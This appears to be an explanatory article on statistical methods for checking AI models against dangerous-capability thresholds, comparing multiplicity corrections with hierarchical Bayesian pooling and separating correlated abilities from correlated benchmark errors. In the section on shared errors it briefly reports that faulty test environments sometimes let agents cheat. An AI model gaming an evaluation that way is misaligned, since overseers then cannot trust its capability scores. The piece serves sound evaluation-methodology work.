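# Correlated AI benchmarks and hierarchical Bayesian pooling as an alternative to multiplicity corrections

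## Checking one model against many capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards. Two examples are the ability to help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon and the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Before releasing a model, the developer runs it on a set of benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with scoring rules, and uses the scores to judge whether the model has reached any threshold. Each score depends partly on chance, so a developer who looks at dozens of scores should expect several to be too high, and one of those may wrongly indicate that the model has reached a threshold.

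Statisticians usually handle this with a multiplicity correction, a rule that requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many tests. Some would rather drop the correction and fit a single Bayesian model to all the scores, so that results on one benchmark help to estimate ability on the rest. This approach is appealing for AI because an AI model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. It is less clear that the approach can replace the correction.

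### What developers check before a release

One general-purpose model can be dangerous in several unrelated ways that need different safeguards. A filter for questions about viruses, for example, does nothing to stop an automated cyberattack. A model can also cross one threshold without crossing another. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of the models it launched in November 2026 Critical for cybersecurity and High, the level below, for biology and chemistry. Only one of the two reached High for AI self-improvement. Regulation is another reason to check several thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out that September, links the company's risk assessments to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Government evaluators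 such as the UK AI Security Institute test many of the same models and face the same statistical problem.

The clearest recent threshold crossing in cybersecurity is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The company based its decision on both automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Anthropic uses two tiers, and placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower one while noting that it was getting closer to the upper. Part of the evidence was ExploitBench, which uses 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets five attempts at each, and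 the score counts how many of 16 steps towards a full exploit it completes. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80. Anthropic describes the tiers in words and doesn't tie them to a number of steps.

Biology has more numbers. Anthropic separates serious help with known weapons (a threshold it calls CB-1) from the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon would need (CB-2), and it sets marks of "notable capability" on individual tests:

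- On two long virology tasks the mark is 0.80. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.
- On a multiple-choice virology test the mark is the experts' average, 0.221. The model scored 0.58.
- On a task about evading the screening that gene-synthesis companies carry out, the lower of two concern levels requires success on all ten pathogens. The model succeeded on one.
- Two sequence-modelling tasks, run with the company Dyno Therapeutics, add five more marks, which human participants or an existing protein model set.

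That makes ten thresholds. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 but had not crossed CB-2, and it relied heavily on expert testers for the second conclusion.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by automation. The company looks for a sustained doubling of its pace. It also uses a benchmark, CoBench, on which the model must diagnose real faults that Anthropic's engineers solved in the past. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace the staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The independent evaluator METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, but it used them to form a general picture and did not test them against Anthropic's threshold. By November, whether the pace had doubled was in dispute. *Fable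 and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for the next version, cites a METR estimate that AI had sped up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3 times. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed, and Mowshowitz objects. METR's estimate alone is not precise enough to establish whether the speedup was above or below 2 times.

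Anthropic mentions no multiplicity correction in its accounts of the biology checks, the AI research checks, the cyber tiers or ExploitBench, though it gives 95% intervals for some scores. The absence is understandable, because a correction adjusts a formal decision rule and these decisions are mostly judgement. Mowshowitz calls them "a function of vibes", though he thinks the results are mostly good, and asks what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold. Without an answer, nobody can work out how often the procedure would go wrong.

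### Ability, error and evidence

In the strict sense, a *threshold check* tests whether a model's true ability on one benchmark exceeds a level set in advance. *Ability* means the score the model would get with unlimited tasks and runs. Evaluators can observe only a score from a limited number of tasks and runs, and the difference between that score and the model's ability is the *sampling error*.

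The *standard error* is the typical size of the gap. More exactly, it is the standard deviation of the scores the evaluator would get by repeating the whole measurement many times with fresh tasks. For a benchmark of n independent pass-or-fail tasks and an ability of p, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks and an ability of 0.80, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04.

Scores can also change when the test software does. When Anthropic updated the software for its multiple-choice virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. A standard error computed from the number of tasks would not include this source of variation.

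A threshold check can produce a *false alarm*, in which the evaluator declares the threshold crossed when the ability is at or below it, or a *miss*, in which the ability is above the threshold and the evaluator fails to say so. Anthropic's cyber safeguards block some harmless requests, and on most interfaces an older model answers the requests they flag, so a false alarm would inconvenience users unnecessarily. After a miss, the public gets the dangerous capability without those safeguards.

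The *p-value* is the probability that a model whose ability sits exactly at the threshold would score at least as high as the score observed. Suppose, for illustration, that the two virology scores above had a standard error of 0.04. The 0.81 would lie a quarter of a standard error above the 0.80 threshold, and a model with an ability of exactly 0.80 would do that well or better 40% of the time. The 0.87 would lie 1.75 standard errors above the threshold, with a p-value of 0.04. Evaluators usually declare a crossing when the p-value is below 0.05. If sampling error follows a normal distribution, this requires a score more than 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. Only the 0.87 meets that requirement, although both scores exceed 0.80.

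The convention requires evidence of danger before a developer acts, but developers often act unless the evidence shows that the capability is safely low. Before the Astra release, OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed CB-1 because it cannot be confident that they have not.

### How false alarms add up

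Take m threshold checks, each at the 5% level, and suppose that the model's ability sits exactly at every threshold. A single check then avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95. If the sampling errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all m checks avoid one with probability 0.95^m. The probability of at least one false alarm in the set, which statisticians call the *family-wise error rate*, is whatever remains:

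$$\text{family-wise error rate} = 1 - 0.95^m$$

This gives 14% for three checks, 37% for nine, and 64% for twenty. Anthropic has ten marks in biology, and ten independent checks would give 40%.

These figures assume the worst case, in which every ability is exactly at its threshold. A model far below a threshold rarely scores far above it. If all nine abilities were one standard error below their thresholds, a false alarm would require a sampling error of more than 2.645 standard errors, and the chance of at least one false alarm would drop from 37% to about 4%. An evaluator doesn't know the abilities in advance, so the classical approach guards against the worst case.

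The simplest guard is the *Bonferroni correction*. To keep the family-wise error rate at or below α, the evaluator tests each of the m hypotheses at the level

$$\frac{\alpha}{m}$$

The guarantee holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and m probabilities of α/m add up to α. This doesn't require independence, so it applies however the sampling errors are correlated. With nine checks and α = 0.05, each check uses a significance level of 0.0056, and the cut-off rises from 1.645 to 2.54 standard errors.

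If the tests are independent, the evaluator can do very slightly better by solving the family-wise formula backwards. Setting 1 − (1 − a)^m equal to α and solving for the level a of each test gives the *Šidák correction*:

$$a = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^{1/m}$$

For nine checks, Šidák's rule gives a significance level of 0.0057 per check, a cut-off of 2.53. The gain over Bonferroni is negligible, and the rule can fail when the errors are negatively dependent. Corrections that account for positive dependence between tests can gain more.

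Either rule prevents false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose a model's true ability is two standard errors above a threshold. An uncorrected check misses this 36% of the time, while a check using the Bonferroni cut-off for nine checks misses it about 70% of the time. In most sciences, a miss is an overlooked discovery that somebody else may make later. Here, it is a dangerous capability overlooked in a model that is about to go on sale, so the usual preference for avoiding false alarms may not apply.

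A milder standard is the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of all alarms that are false (counted as zero if there are no alarms). An evaluator who declares that a model has crossed twenty thresholds, and is wrong about one, has failed by the family-wise standard, even though only one alarm in twenty is false. The false discovery rate suits screening, where a better follow-up test can catch the errors. It suits release decisions less well if a single false alarm is enough to hold back the model.

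### Priors, posteriors and hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the ability itself, whereas the methods so far concern how often a procedure errs over imagined repetitions. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing what the analyst thinks the ability might be before seeing the score. The score then changes the prior into a *posterior*, which gives the probability that the ability is above the threshold, given the data and the assumptions. With several benchmarks, the analyst can use a *hierarchical model*, which treats the abilities as draws from a common distribution and estimates its centre and spread from the data along with the abilities. The scores on the other benchmarks then help to form the prior for each ability. If one score is high and many others are low, the estimate of that ability moves down towards the group, by an amount that depends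 on how much the abilities seem to differ. The result depends a good deal on the analyst's assumptions, above all the assumption that the benchmarks belong together in one group.

### Nine invented benchmarks

An invented example shows how much the approaches' results can differ. A developer checks one model on nine benchmarks, three in each of three domains. Each benchmark has its own threshold, so the developer puts the results on one scale by subtracting the threshold from each score and dividing by the score's standard error. Each result then has a standard error of 1, and a positive result means the score is above the threshold.

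| Domain | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Third benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Biology | −0.7 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| AI research | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

The mean of the nine is −1.0, and all are negative except the first cyber benchmark, at 2.0. Its one-sided p-value is 0.023, so it exceeds the uncorrected cut-off of 1.645 but not the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.54. (Equivalently, multiplying the p-value by nine gives 0.20.) The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the best-known way to control the false discovery rate, does not flag it either.

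So an evaluator who had run only that cyber benchmark would declare the threshold crossed, while a colleague who ran it alongside eight others and corrected for nine checks would not, although the model, the tasks and the score of 2.0 are the same. Many people find it odd that running a virology benchmark should raise the standard of proof for hacking. The correction does not use the scores on the other eight benchmarks, so eight excellent scores would have raised the cut-off by just as much.

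A hierarchical analysis does use the other scores. Eight results below their thresholds are some reason to suspect that luck helped the ninth, and the two other cyber results, at −0.4 and −1.0, may be stronger evidence of this than the six from other areas. But a model can be unusually good at one thing. For example, OpenAI's ratings for its November models are higher in cybersecurity than in biology. An evaluator who expects every ability to lie near the average could wrongly dismiss the kind of result the checks are meant to find. The developer still has to decide whether to treat this model as having crossed the first cyber threshold.

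## Correlated abilities and correlated errors

A common objection to the correction is that nine checks on one AI model aren't really nine separate tests. AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, so a rule that allows for each check going wrong on its own must be too strict. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, contains a typical version. It reports 21 tests across combinations of models and datasets, and describes Bonferroni as conservative because all of them involve the same method applied to related models. (The correction made no difference there, since every p-value was below 0.0001.)

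Abilities are correlated if models that are good at hacking also tend to be good at biology. Errors are correlated if chance tends to push a model's hacking and biology scores in the same direction. Only correlated errors make Bonferroni too strict, but when the same few models lead every column of a leaderboard, it is mostly a sign of correlated abilities.

### Why only the errors matter for false alarms

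Write X for a model's score on benchmark k, θ for its ability and e for the sampling error:

$$X_k = \theta_k + e_k$$

Across many models, and assuming that errors have nothing to do with abilities, the covariance between the scores on two benchmarks is

$$\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = \text{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \text{Cov}(e_1, e_2)$$

Either term can produce a correlated leaderboard. But a threshold check concerns one model, whose abilities are fixed numbers. The evaluator doesn't know them, but they stay the same however often the evaluator repeats the measurement. Put everything in units of the standard error, and let t be the threshold and c the cut-off. The evaluator declares a crossing when the score exceeds the threshold by more than c, which happens when

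$$e_k > c + (t_k - \theta_k)$$

In the worst case, every ability equals its threshold, so the bracket is zero and a false alarm occurs whenever an error is larger than c. The chance of at least one false alarm then depends only on the joint distribution of the nine errors, not on how abilities correlate across other models.

If the nine benchmarks use different tasks and separate runs, the errors can be independent, and Bonferroni's rule gives a true family-wise error rate of

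$$1 - (1 - 0.05/9)^9 = 4.9\%$$

against a nominal 5%. The rule is too strict by a tenth of a percentage point.

As an extreme case, suppose we draw nine separate sets of tasks at random from one huge pool and call each set a benchmark. Any given model has the same ability on all nine, so abilities correlate perfectly across models. But a lucky draw of tasks in one set doesn't make a lucky draw in another more likely, so nine uncorrected checks at the 5% level still produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

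An evaluator who checks many models might care about the average false-alarm rate across them rather than a guarantee for each. Correlation between abilities affects that average because it changes how often several abilities are near their thresholds together, but the effect can be tiny. Suppose each ability is equally likely to be exactly at its threshold or so far below it that a false alarm is impossible. If all nine abilities are always in the same position, half of all models have the full 4.9% risk and the rest have none, so the average is 2.45%. If the abilities are independent, the average is 2.47%.

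Other fields have long drawn this distinction. JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, treats correlation as a property of the random variables in a measurement and not of the physical quantities, which it assumes are fixed. Medical statisticians need to account for both correlated true values and correlated errors when they combine studies. *Multivariate meta-analysis* (Jackson, Riley and White, 2011) uses the example of diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A study measures these on different patients, so the sampling errors are independent. The true values are still likely to be negatively correlated across studies, because a study with a laxer standard for a positive result detects more of the ill and clears fewer of the healthy. By contrast, a study measures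 overall survival and disease-free survival on the same patients, so their sampling errors are positively correlated. In AI evaluation, models take the place of studies and benchmarks the place of outcomes.

### What makes errors move together

Some of the error in a score is specific to each run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified from three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, even though the tasks were the same. This kind of luck on a coding benchmark should be unrelated to luck on a virology test, but errors become correlated when two tests have something in common.

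Comparisons between models can be correlated simply because they share a score. If an evaluator compares model A with B and then with C, a lucky result for A helps it in both comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one false positive occurred in 19.2% of simulations, compared with the 26.5% expected from independent tests. Bonferroni's rule reduced the rate to 4.2%. The paper attributes the difference from independent tests partly to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' question-by-question performance. But if the models are equally variable, the differences A − B and A − C have a correlation of one half because they share A, regardless of the correlation between the models. Bonferroni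 is therefore somewhat conservative here because the comparisons reuse scores, not because the models resemble each other.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which covers corrections for experiments with several success metrics, correctly describes the Bonferroni correction as conservative under positive correlation, provided the correlation is between the test results. Success metrics are usually measured on the same users, but capability checks on one model often have no such overlap. When they do overlap, they can share all of their error. For example, two thresholds set on one benchmark use the same score, so any error in that score affects both checks in the same direction.

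Benchmarks with different tasks may still share computers and a *scaffold* (or harness), the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests that changed only the resources available to a Claude model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with the tightest ones. Five times the memory raised the SWE-bench score by 1.54 points. An evaluator with limited computing resources would therefore tend to get low scores on both. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it did not measure this. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors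 than version 3.0.

Faults can raise scores as well as lower them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that errors in the test environment sometimes let agents cheat. If several benchmarks ran in that environment, they could produce false alarms at the same time. Faulty tasks similarly affect any checks that share them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken.

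Automated graders may be the largest shared influence where answers have no simple key. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the variance of the average score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark judged by language models. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of their instructions for less than 0.5%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which needs no judge, prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. But Messing had excluded one prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. A similar mistake in a template used for nine benchmarks could lower all nine scores.

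Agreement with people, the usual check on an LLM judge, gives less protection than it seems to. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement looks almost perfect. Judges have consistent biases, for example towards longer or more confident answers. Arawjo recommends having people score a small sample, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the results.

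The remaining influence is *elicitation*, the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance. A team that spends a month learning to prompt a new model will probably raise its scores in several domains, and a team with three days will leave them all too low.

The existence of these shared errors is much clearer than their strength across domains. Messing's judge figures come from one benchmark, and Anthropic's two benchmarks both cover computing tasks. An evaluator can't infer from either result how far a scaffold that suits a model in cybersecurity would also suit it in biology.

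When an evaluator adds benchmark scores together, errors from a shared source accumulate instead of partly cancelling as ordinary sampling errors do. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, each calibrated against the same standard resistor, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. A calculation that assumed independent errors would give 0.32 ohms, because it would treat errors that all point the same way as if they partly cancelled. Likewise, adding more benchmarks with the same flawed grader doesn't average out the grader's errors.

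Dependence between tasks *inside* one benchmark is easily confused with dependence between benchmarks. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) found that near-duplicates in collections of attack prompts can lead evaluators to overcount the independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found standard errors more than three times too small on some benchmarks with related questions. When standard errors are too small, every check gives false positives too often. If the overcounting carried over fully to the standard errors, nine independent checks with Bonferroni's cut-off would have a family-wise error rate of 11% at a factor of 1.3 and 75% at a factor of 5.6. Relaxing the correction because "the tasks are correlated" would raise the rate further.

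### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks

Whether shared tasks produce shared errors depends on what the evaluator is trying to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider.

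To see where the extra width comes from, suppose a model attempts each of 100 tasks once. It has a 0.9 chance of solving an easy task and a 0.1 chance of solving a hard one. The benchmark happens to have 50 of each, so the model's expected score is 0.5.

- Attempts are partly luck. The variance of one attempt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives a standard error of √(0.09/100) = 0.03. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and more attempts at the same tasks reduce it.
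- The mix of tasks is also luck, if the evaluator thinks of them as a sample from a population that is half easy and half hard. The solving chances have a variance of 0.16, which adds a standard error of 0.04. This is data noise, and only more tasks reduce it.

For benchmark accuracy the error is 0.03. For generalized accuracy the variances add up to 0.25, and the standard error is 0.05.

Suppose a second check uses the same 100 tasks in a separate run. Whether the two checks' errors are correlated depends on the target, even though the data are the same. If the target is benchmark accuracy, the errors are independent, because the evaluator wants to measure accuracy on these particular tasks and only the attempts are random. If the target is generalized accuracy, an unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores, and the errors have a correlation of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If the checks shared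 only half their tasks, this correlation would be 0.32.

Capability thresholds call for something closer to generalized accuracy, which also matches the definition of ability as the score with unlimited tasks. With ExploitBench, for example, the concern is whether a model could exploit vulnerabilities like the 41 Chrome ones it was tested on. Published intervals often leave out some of the uncertainty in generalizing to other tasks. Messing points out that the intervals in OpenAI's system cards are calculated by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which ignores variation in which problems were included, and that OpenAI warns they may be too narrow. For benchmarks with no tasks in common, though, the choice between the two accuracies changes the size of the errors but not whether they are independent.

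### A weak scaffold

Suppose an evaluator's scaffold is clumsy and lowers all nine scores by one standard error. Other evaluators would have written different scaffolds, so the shortfall varies across evaluators, and it is a shared error because it moves all nine scores together. If the same evaluator repeated the measurement with the same scaffold, the shortfall would never vary and so couldn't be correlated with anything. It would then look like a *bias*, a constant error in one direction.

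Both descriptions are legitimate. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* explains that a "random" component can become "systematic" when the measured quantity is used differently. Messing decides case by case. Prompts and scaffolds are treated as random draws from those an evaluator might have used, while judges are treated as fixed because evaluators normally choose them on purpose.

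For a release decision, the bias is usually the bigger worry. With this scaffold, a single uncorrected check misses a model two standard errors above its threshold 74% of the time, compared with 36% without the bias. The bias is worse if the developer must show that a capability is absent. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* sets up the test this way and includes Bonferroni's correction among its remedies for evaluating several capabilities at once. If the nine abilities are exactly at their thresholds, Bonferroni's correction should limit the chance of any false all-clear to 5%. With the clumsy scaffold and otherwise independent errors, the chance is 44%. Adjusting for the number of tests doesn't remove the bias, so the evaluator needs a better scaffold or an estimate of how much this one lowers the scores.

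Positive dependence makes a correction conservative only if the standard errors already include the shared part of the error. Suppose the scaffold is treated as a random draw that shifts all the scores up or down together, with a standard deviation equal to one standard error. Suppose also that the evaluator's standard errors omit this shift, as standard errors based on tasks or reruns always do. Bonferroni's rule then lets through at least one false alarm about 18% of the time, even though the nine errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the rule would, by the usual argument, be too strict.

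Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six scaffolds. Scores varied with how well the scaffold suited the model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which count only variation between reruns, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also accounted for the scaffolds and the sampling of tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

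### Using each kind of dependence

Known dependence between errors can justify a less strict cut-off. If all nine errors were identical, the nine checks would produce false alarms together or not at all. Bonferroni's rule would then hold the family-wise rate to 0.56% when the evaluator had asked for 5%, which testing each benchmark at 5% would achieve. Real cases lie between independent and identical errors, and methods such as Westfall and Young's resampling procedure can take advantage of the dependence. Dependence does not change the expected number of false alarms. Nine checks at 5% produce 0.45 false alarms on average, and if the errors are identical, there is a 5% chance of nine at once.

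Dependence between abilities can instead inform the prior in a hierarchical model. To see how differently the two kinds work, take two benchmarks with scores measured from their thresholds and standard errors of 1. Suppose that, across models, both abilities vary normally around their thresholds with a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ with subscript θ be the correlation between the abilities, and ρ with subscript e the correlation between the errors. The posterior mean of the first ability is

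$$\frac{[2 - \rho_\theta(\rho_\theta + \rho_e)]\,X_1 + (\rho_\theta - \rho_e)\,X_2}{4 - (\rho_\theta + \rho_e)^2}$$

The second score enters through the *difference* between the correlations. For a first score of 2.0 and a second of −1.0, the estimates are:

| Correlation of abilities | Correlation of errors | Estimate of the first ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.26 |
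| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |

If abilities are correlated, a poor second score suggests a weaker model, so the estimate of its ability on the first benchmark falls. The estimate rises if errors are correlated, because a poor second score then suggests a bad grader or a computer with too few resources, which probably lowered the first score too. When the two correlations are equal, the second score doesn't change the estimate.

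The middle two rows would produce the same leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.3 between the scores. A hierarchical model that attributed all of that correlation to shared ability could therefore move an estimate in the wrong direction. Testing more models under the same conditions would not show whether the correlation came from shared ability or shared error. For correlated measurements, JCGM recommends varying the shared influence, which for AI would mean rerunning the same models on both benchmarks with a different scaffold, grader or computing cluster.

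## How much corrections lose when tests are dependent

If an evaluator knows that the errors on several benchmarks are positively correlated, they can use a less strict cut-off than Bonferroni's and still keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. With nine checks, though, the cut-off can be only slightly less strict unless the correlation is very high.

### The union bound

Bonferroni's guarantee has a short proof. Suppose a model is at or below N of its m thresholds, so that N of the checks could produce a false alarm. Write F with subscript k for the event that check k does so. Each of these events has a probability of at most α/m, and therefore

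$$P(F_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_N) \;\le\; P(F_1) + \dots + P(F_N) \;\le\; N \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \;\le\; \alpha$$

The first inequality is the *union bound*. The left side is the probability of at least one false alarm, so an evaluation with three false alarms counts once there and three times in the sum. The sum therefore can't be smaller than the left side, however the events are related. Hemerik (2026) gives the same proof in *Multiple Testing*, assuming only that each p-value is valid by itself.

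Bonferroni's guarantee holds whether or not the test statistics are independent, although Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) write in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that the correction implicitly assumes independence. Šidák's formula does assume it, because it multiplies probabilities together. The mistake makes little difference in their example, a programme for premature babies tested at eight sites, because each site enrolled different children. It matters more in a debate about correlated benchmarks, where it could suggest that dependence makes the correction invalid.

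Bonferroni's bound is exact only when false alarms never coincide, so it is slightly conservative even for independent tests. For example, nine p-values could be spaced equally around a circle of circumference 1, starting from a random point. Each p-value is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as it should be for an ability exactly at its threshold, but no two can both fall below 0.0056, Bonferroni's cutoff for nine checks. Bonferroni's family-wise error rate is then exactly 5%, while Šidák's slightly looser rule gives 5.1%, just over the limit. Benchmark errors are unlikely to behave like this, but no other form of dependence among nine checks can give either rule a higher error rate.

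### The loss with nine checks

If all nine abilities are exactly at their thresholds, Bonferroni's error rate is 4.9% with independent errors and 0.56% with identical ones. For correlations in between, split each error into a part that all the checks share and a part of its own:

$$e_k = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_k$$

Here W and the nine E's are independent standard normal variables, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors. Once W is fixed, the errors are independent, so the probability that all nine stay below a cut-off c is

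$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \sqrt{\rho}\,W}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^{9}$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Averaging this over W gives the probability of no false alarm. The exact cut-off is the value of c that makes the average 95%.

| Correlation of errors | Bonferroni's actual error rate | Exact cut-off | Chance of missing an ability two standard errors above its threshold, at the exact cut-off |
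|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 2.53 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 2.42 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 2.06 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.56% | 1.645 | 36% |

The Bonferroni cut-off is 2.54 in every row, and an evaluator using it misses such an ability about 70% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator who knows the correlation exactly would detect the ability about four percentage points more often, and one who dropped the correction altogether would detect it 34 points more often. Most of the power lost to a correction therefore comes from having nine checks, and little comes from ignoring the correlation between their errors.

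The row for 0.5 matches the case studied in Dunnett (1955), *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, which worked out the cut-offs for comparing up to nine treatments with one control group. When the groups are of equal size, the shared control gives any two comparisons a correlation of 0.5, just as a shared model does. Dunnett pointed out that an earlier method had wrongly treated the comparisons as independent. Comparing nine models with one measured human baseline would have the same structure.

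Bonferroni's extra strictness under dependence still has some benefit, because it limits the expected number of false alarms (the sum in the union bound) to 0.05. With the exact cut-off for identical errors, that number can rise to 0.45. The difference may matter to a developer who would have to add a separate safeguard for each false alarm.

### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's rule is also stricter than necessary when a model has crossed some of the thresholds, even if the tests are independent. By the union bound, the family-wise error rate is at most Nα/m, so if a model has crossed six of nine thresholds, leaving N = 3, the rule holds the error rate to at most 1.7% when the evaluator asked for 5%. *Holm's procedure* recovers some of the lost power. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/9. If it passes, the evaluator compares the next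 with α/8, then the next with α/7, and so on until one fails. Each threshold whose p-value passed counts as crossed.

The guarantee again needs only the union bound. If N abilities are at or below their thresholds, the chance that any of their p-values is α/N or smaller is at most α. When the procedure produces its first false alarm, all the crossings it declared earlier were real, so at least N checks remain and the current cut-off is at most α/N. A false alarm therefore requires one of those N p-values to be α/N or smaller.

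Suppose five of the nine p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.008, and the rest are large. Bonferroni's rule accepts three crossings and Holm's accepts all five. Holm's procedure never accepts fewer than Bonferroni's and is valid under the same conditions, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's. However, Holm's procedure can easily accept no more than Bonferroni's. Hemerik tests 279 predictors of house prices in Ames, Iowa, and Bonferroni's rule accepts 36. Holm's procedure then raises the cut-off from 0.00018 to 0.00021, still below the next p-value of 0.00024, so it accepts the same 36.

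Holm's procedure is also no better than Bonferroni's at detecting a single high score. In the invented example, the first cyber benchmark has the smallest p-value, 0.023. This is above Holm's first cut-off of 0.0056, which is the same as Bonferroni's, so the procedure stops without rejecting any hypothesis.

### Finding the cut-off by resampling

When every ability is at its threshold, at least one false alarm occurs if the largest error exceeds the cut-off. The lowest safe common cut-off is therefore the 95th percentile of the largest error. The *maximum-statistic method* uses this percentile, and it gives the exact cut-offs in the table. Strong positive dependence makes the largest error smaller on average and so lowers the cut-off.

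Evaluators seldom know the correlation between errors. Westfall and Young's method, published in 1993, estimates the distribution of the maximum by *resampling*, which means generating many artificial data sets from the real one. For threshold checks, a version could work like this:

1. Draw a new set of tasks at random from the original tasks, allowing repeats. Checks that share tasks must use the same draw.
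2. For each check, calculate how far the new score lies above the original score, in standard errors. These differences imitate the sampling errors.
3. Record the largest difference.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.
5. Accept every crossing whose result exceeds the cut-off. Remove those checks, find the percentile again for the ones that remain, and continue until no more pass.

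The fifth step improves on a single cut-off the way Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni's. Related checks use the same draw because separate draws would destroy the dependence that the method is meant to measure.

Statisticians call drawing with repeats the *bootstrap*, and they often call the stepwise bootstrap version the Romano–Wolf method. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes this method using confidence intervals. The analyst builds intervals with 95% confidence that all of them contain the true values, rejects the hypotheses whose intervals exclude zero, and then builds narrower intervals for the rest.

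Westfall and Young's method can also shuffle data instead of redrawing it. Hemerik illustrates this with five cars, testing whether fuel economy is related to any of ten other features. There are 120 ways to shuffle the fuel figures among the cars. Each shuffle produces ten artificial correlations, and Hemerik keeps the largest in absolute size. At a 10% error rate, the cut-off is 0.931. Two of the real correlations, 0.953 and 0.941, exceed it. Without those two features, the cut-off falls to 0.929, and none of the other eight correlations reaches it.

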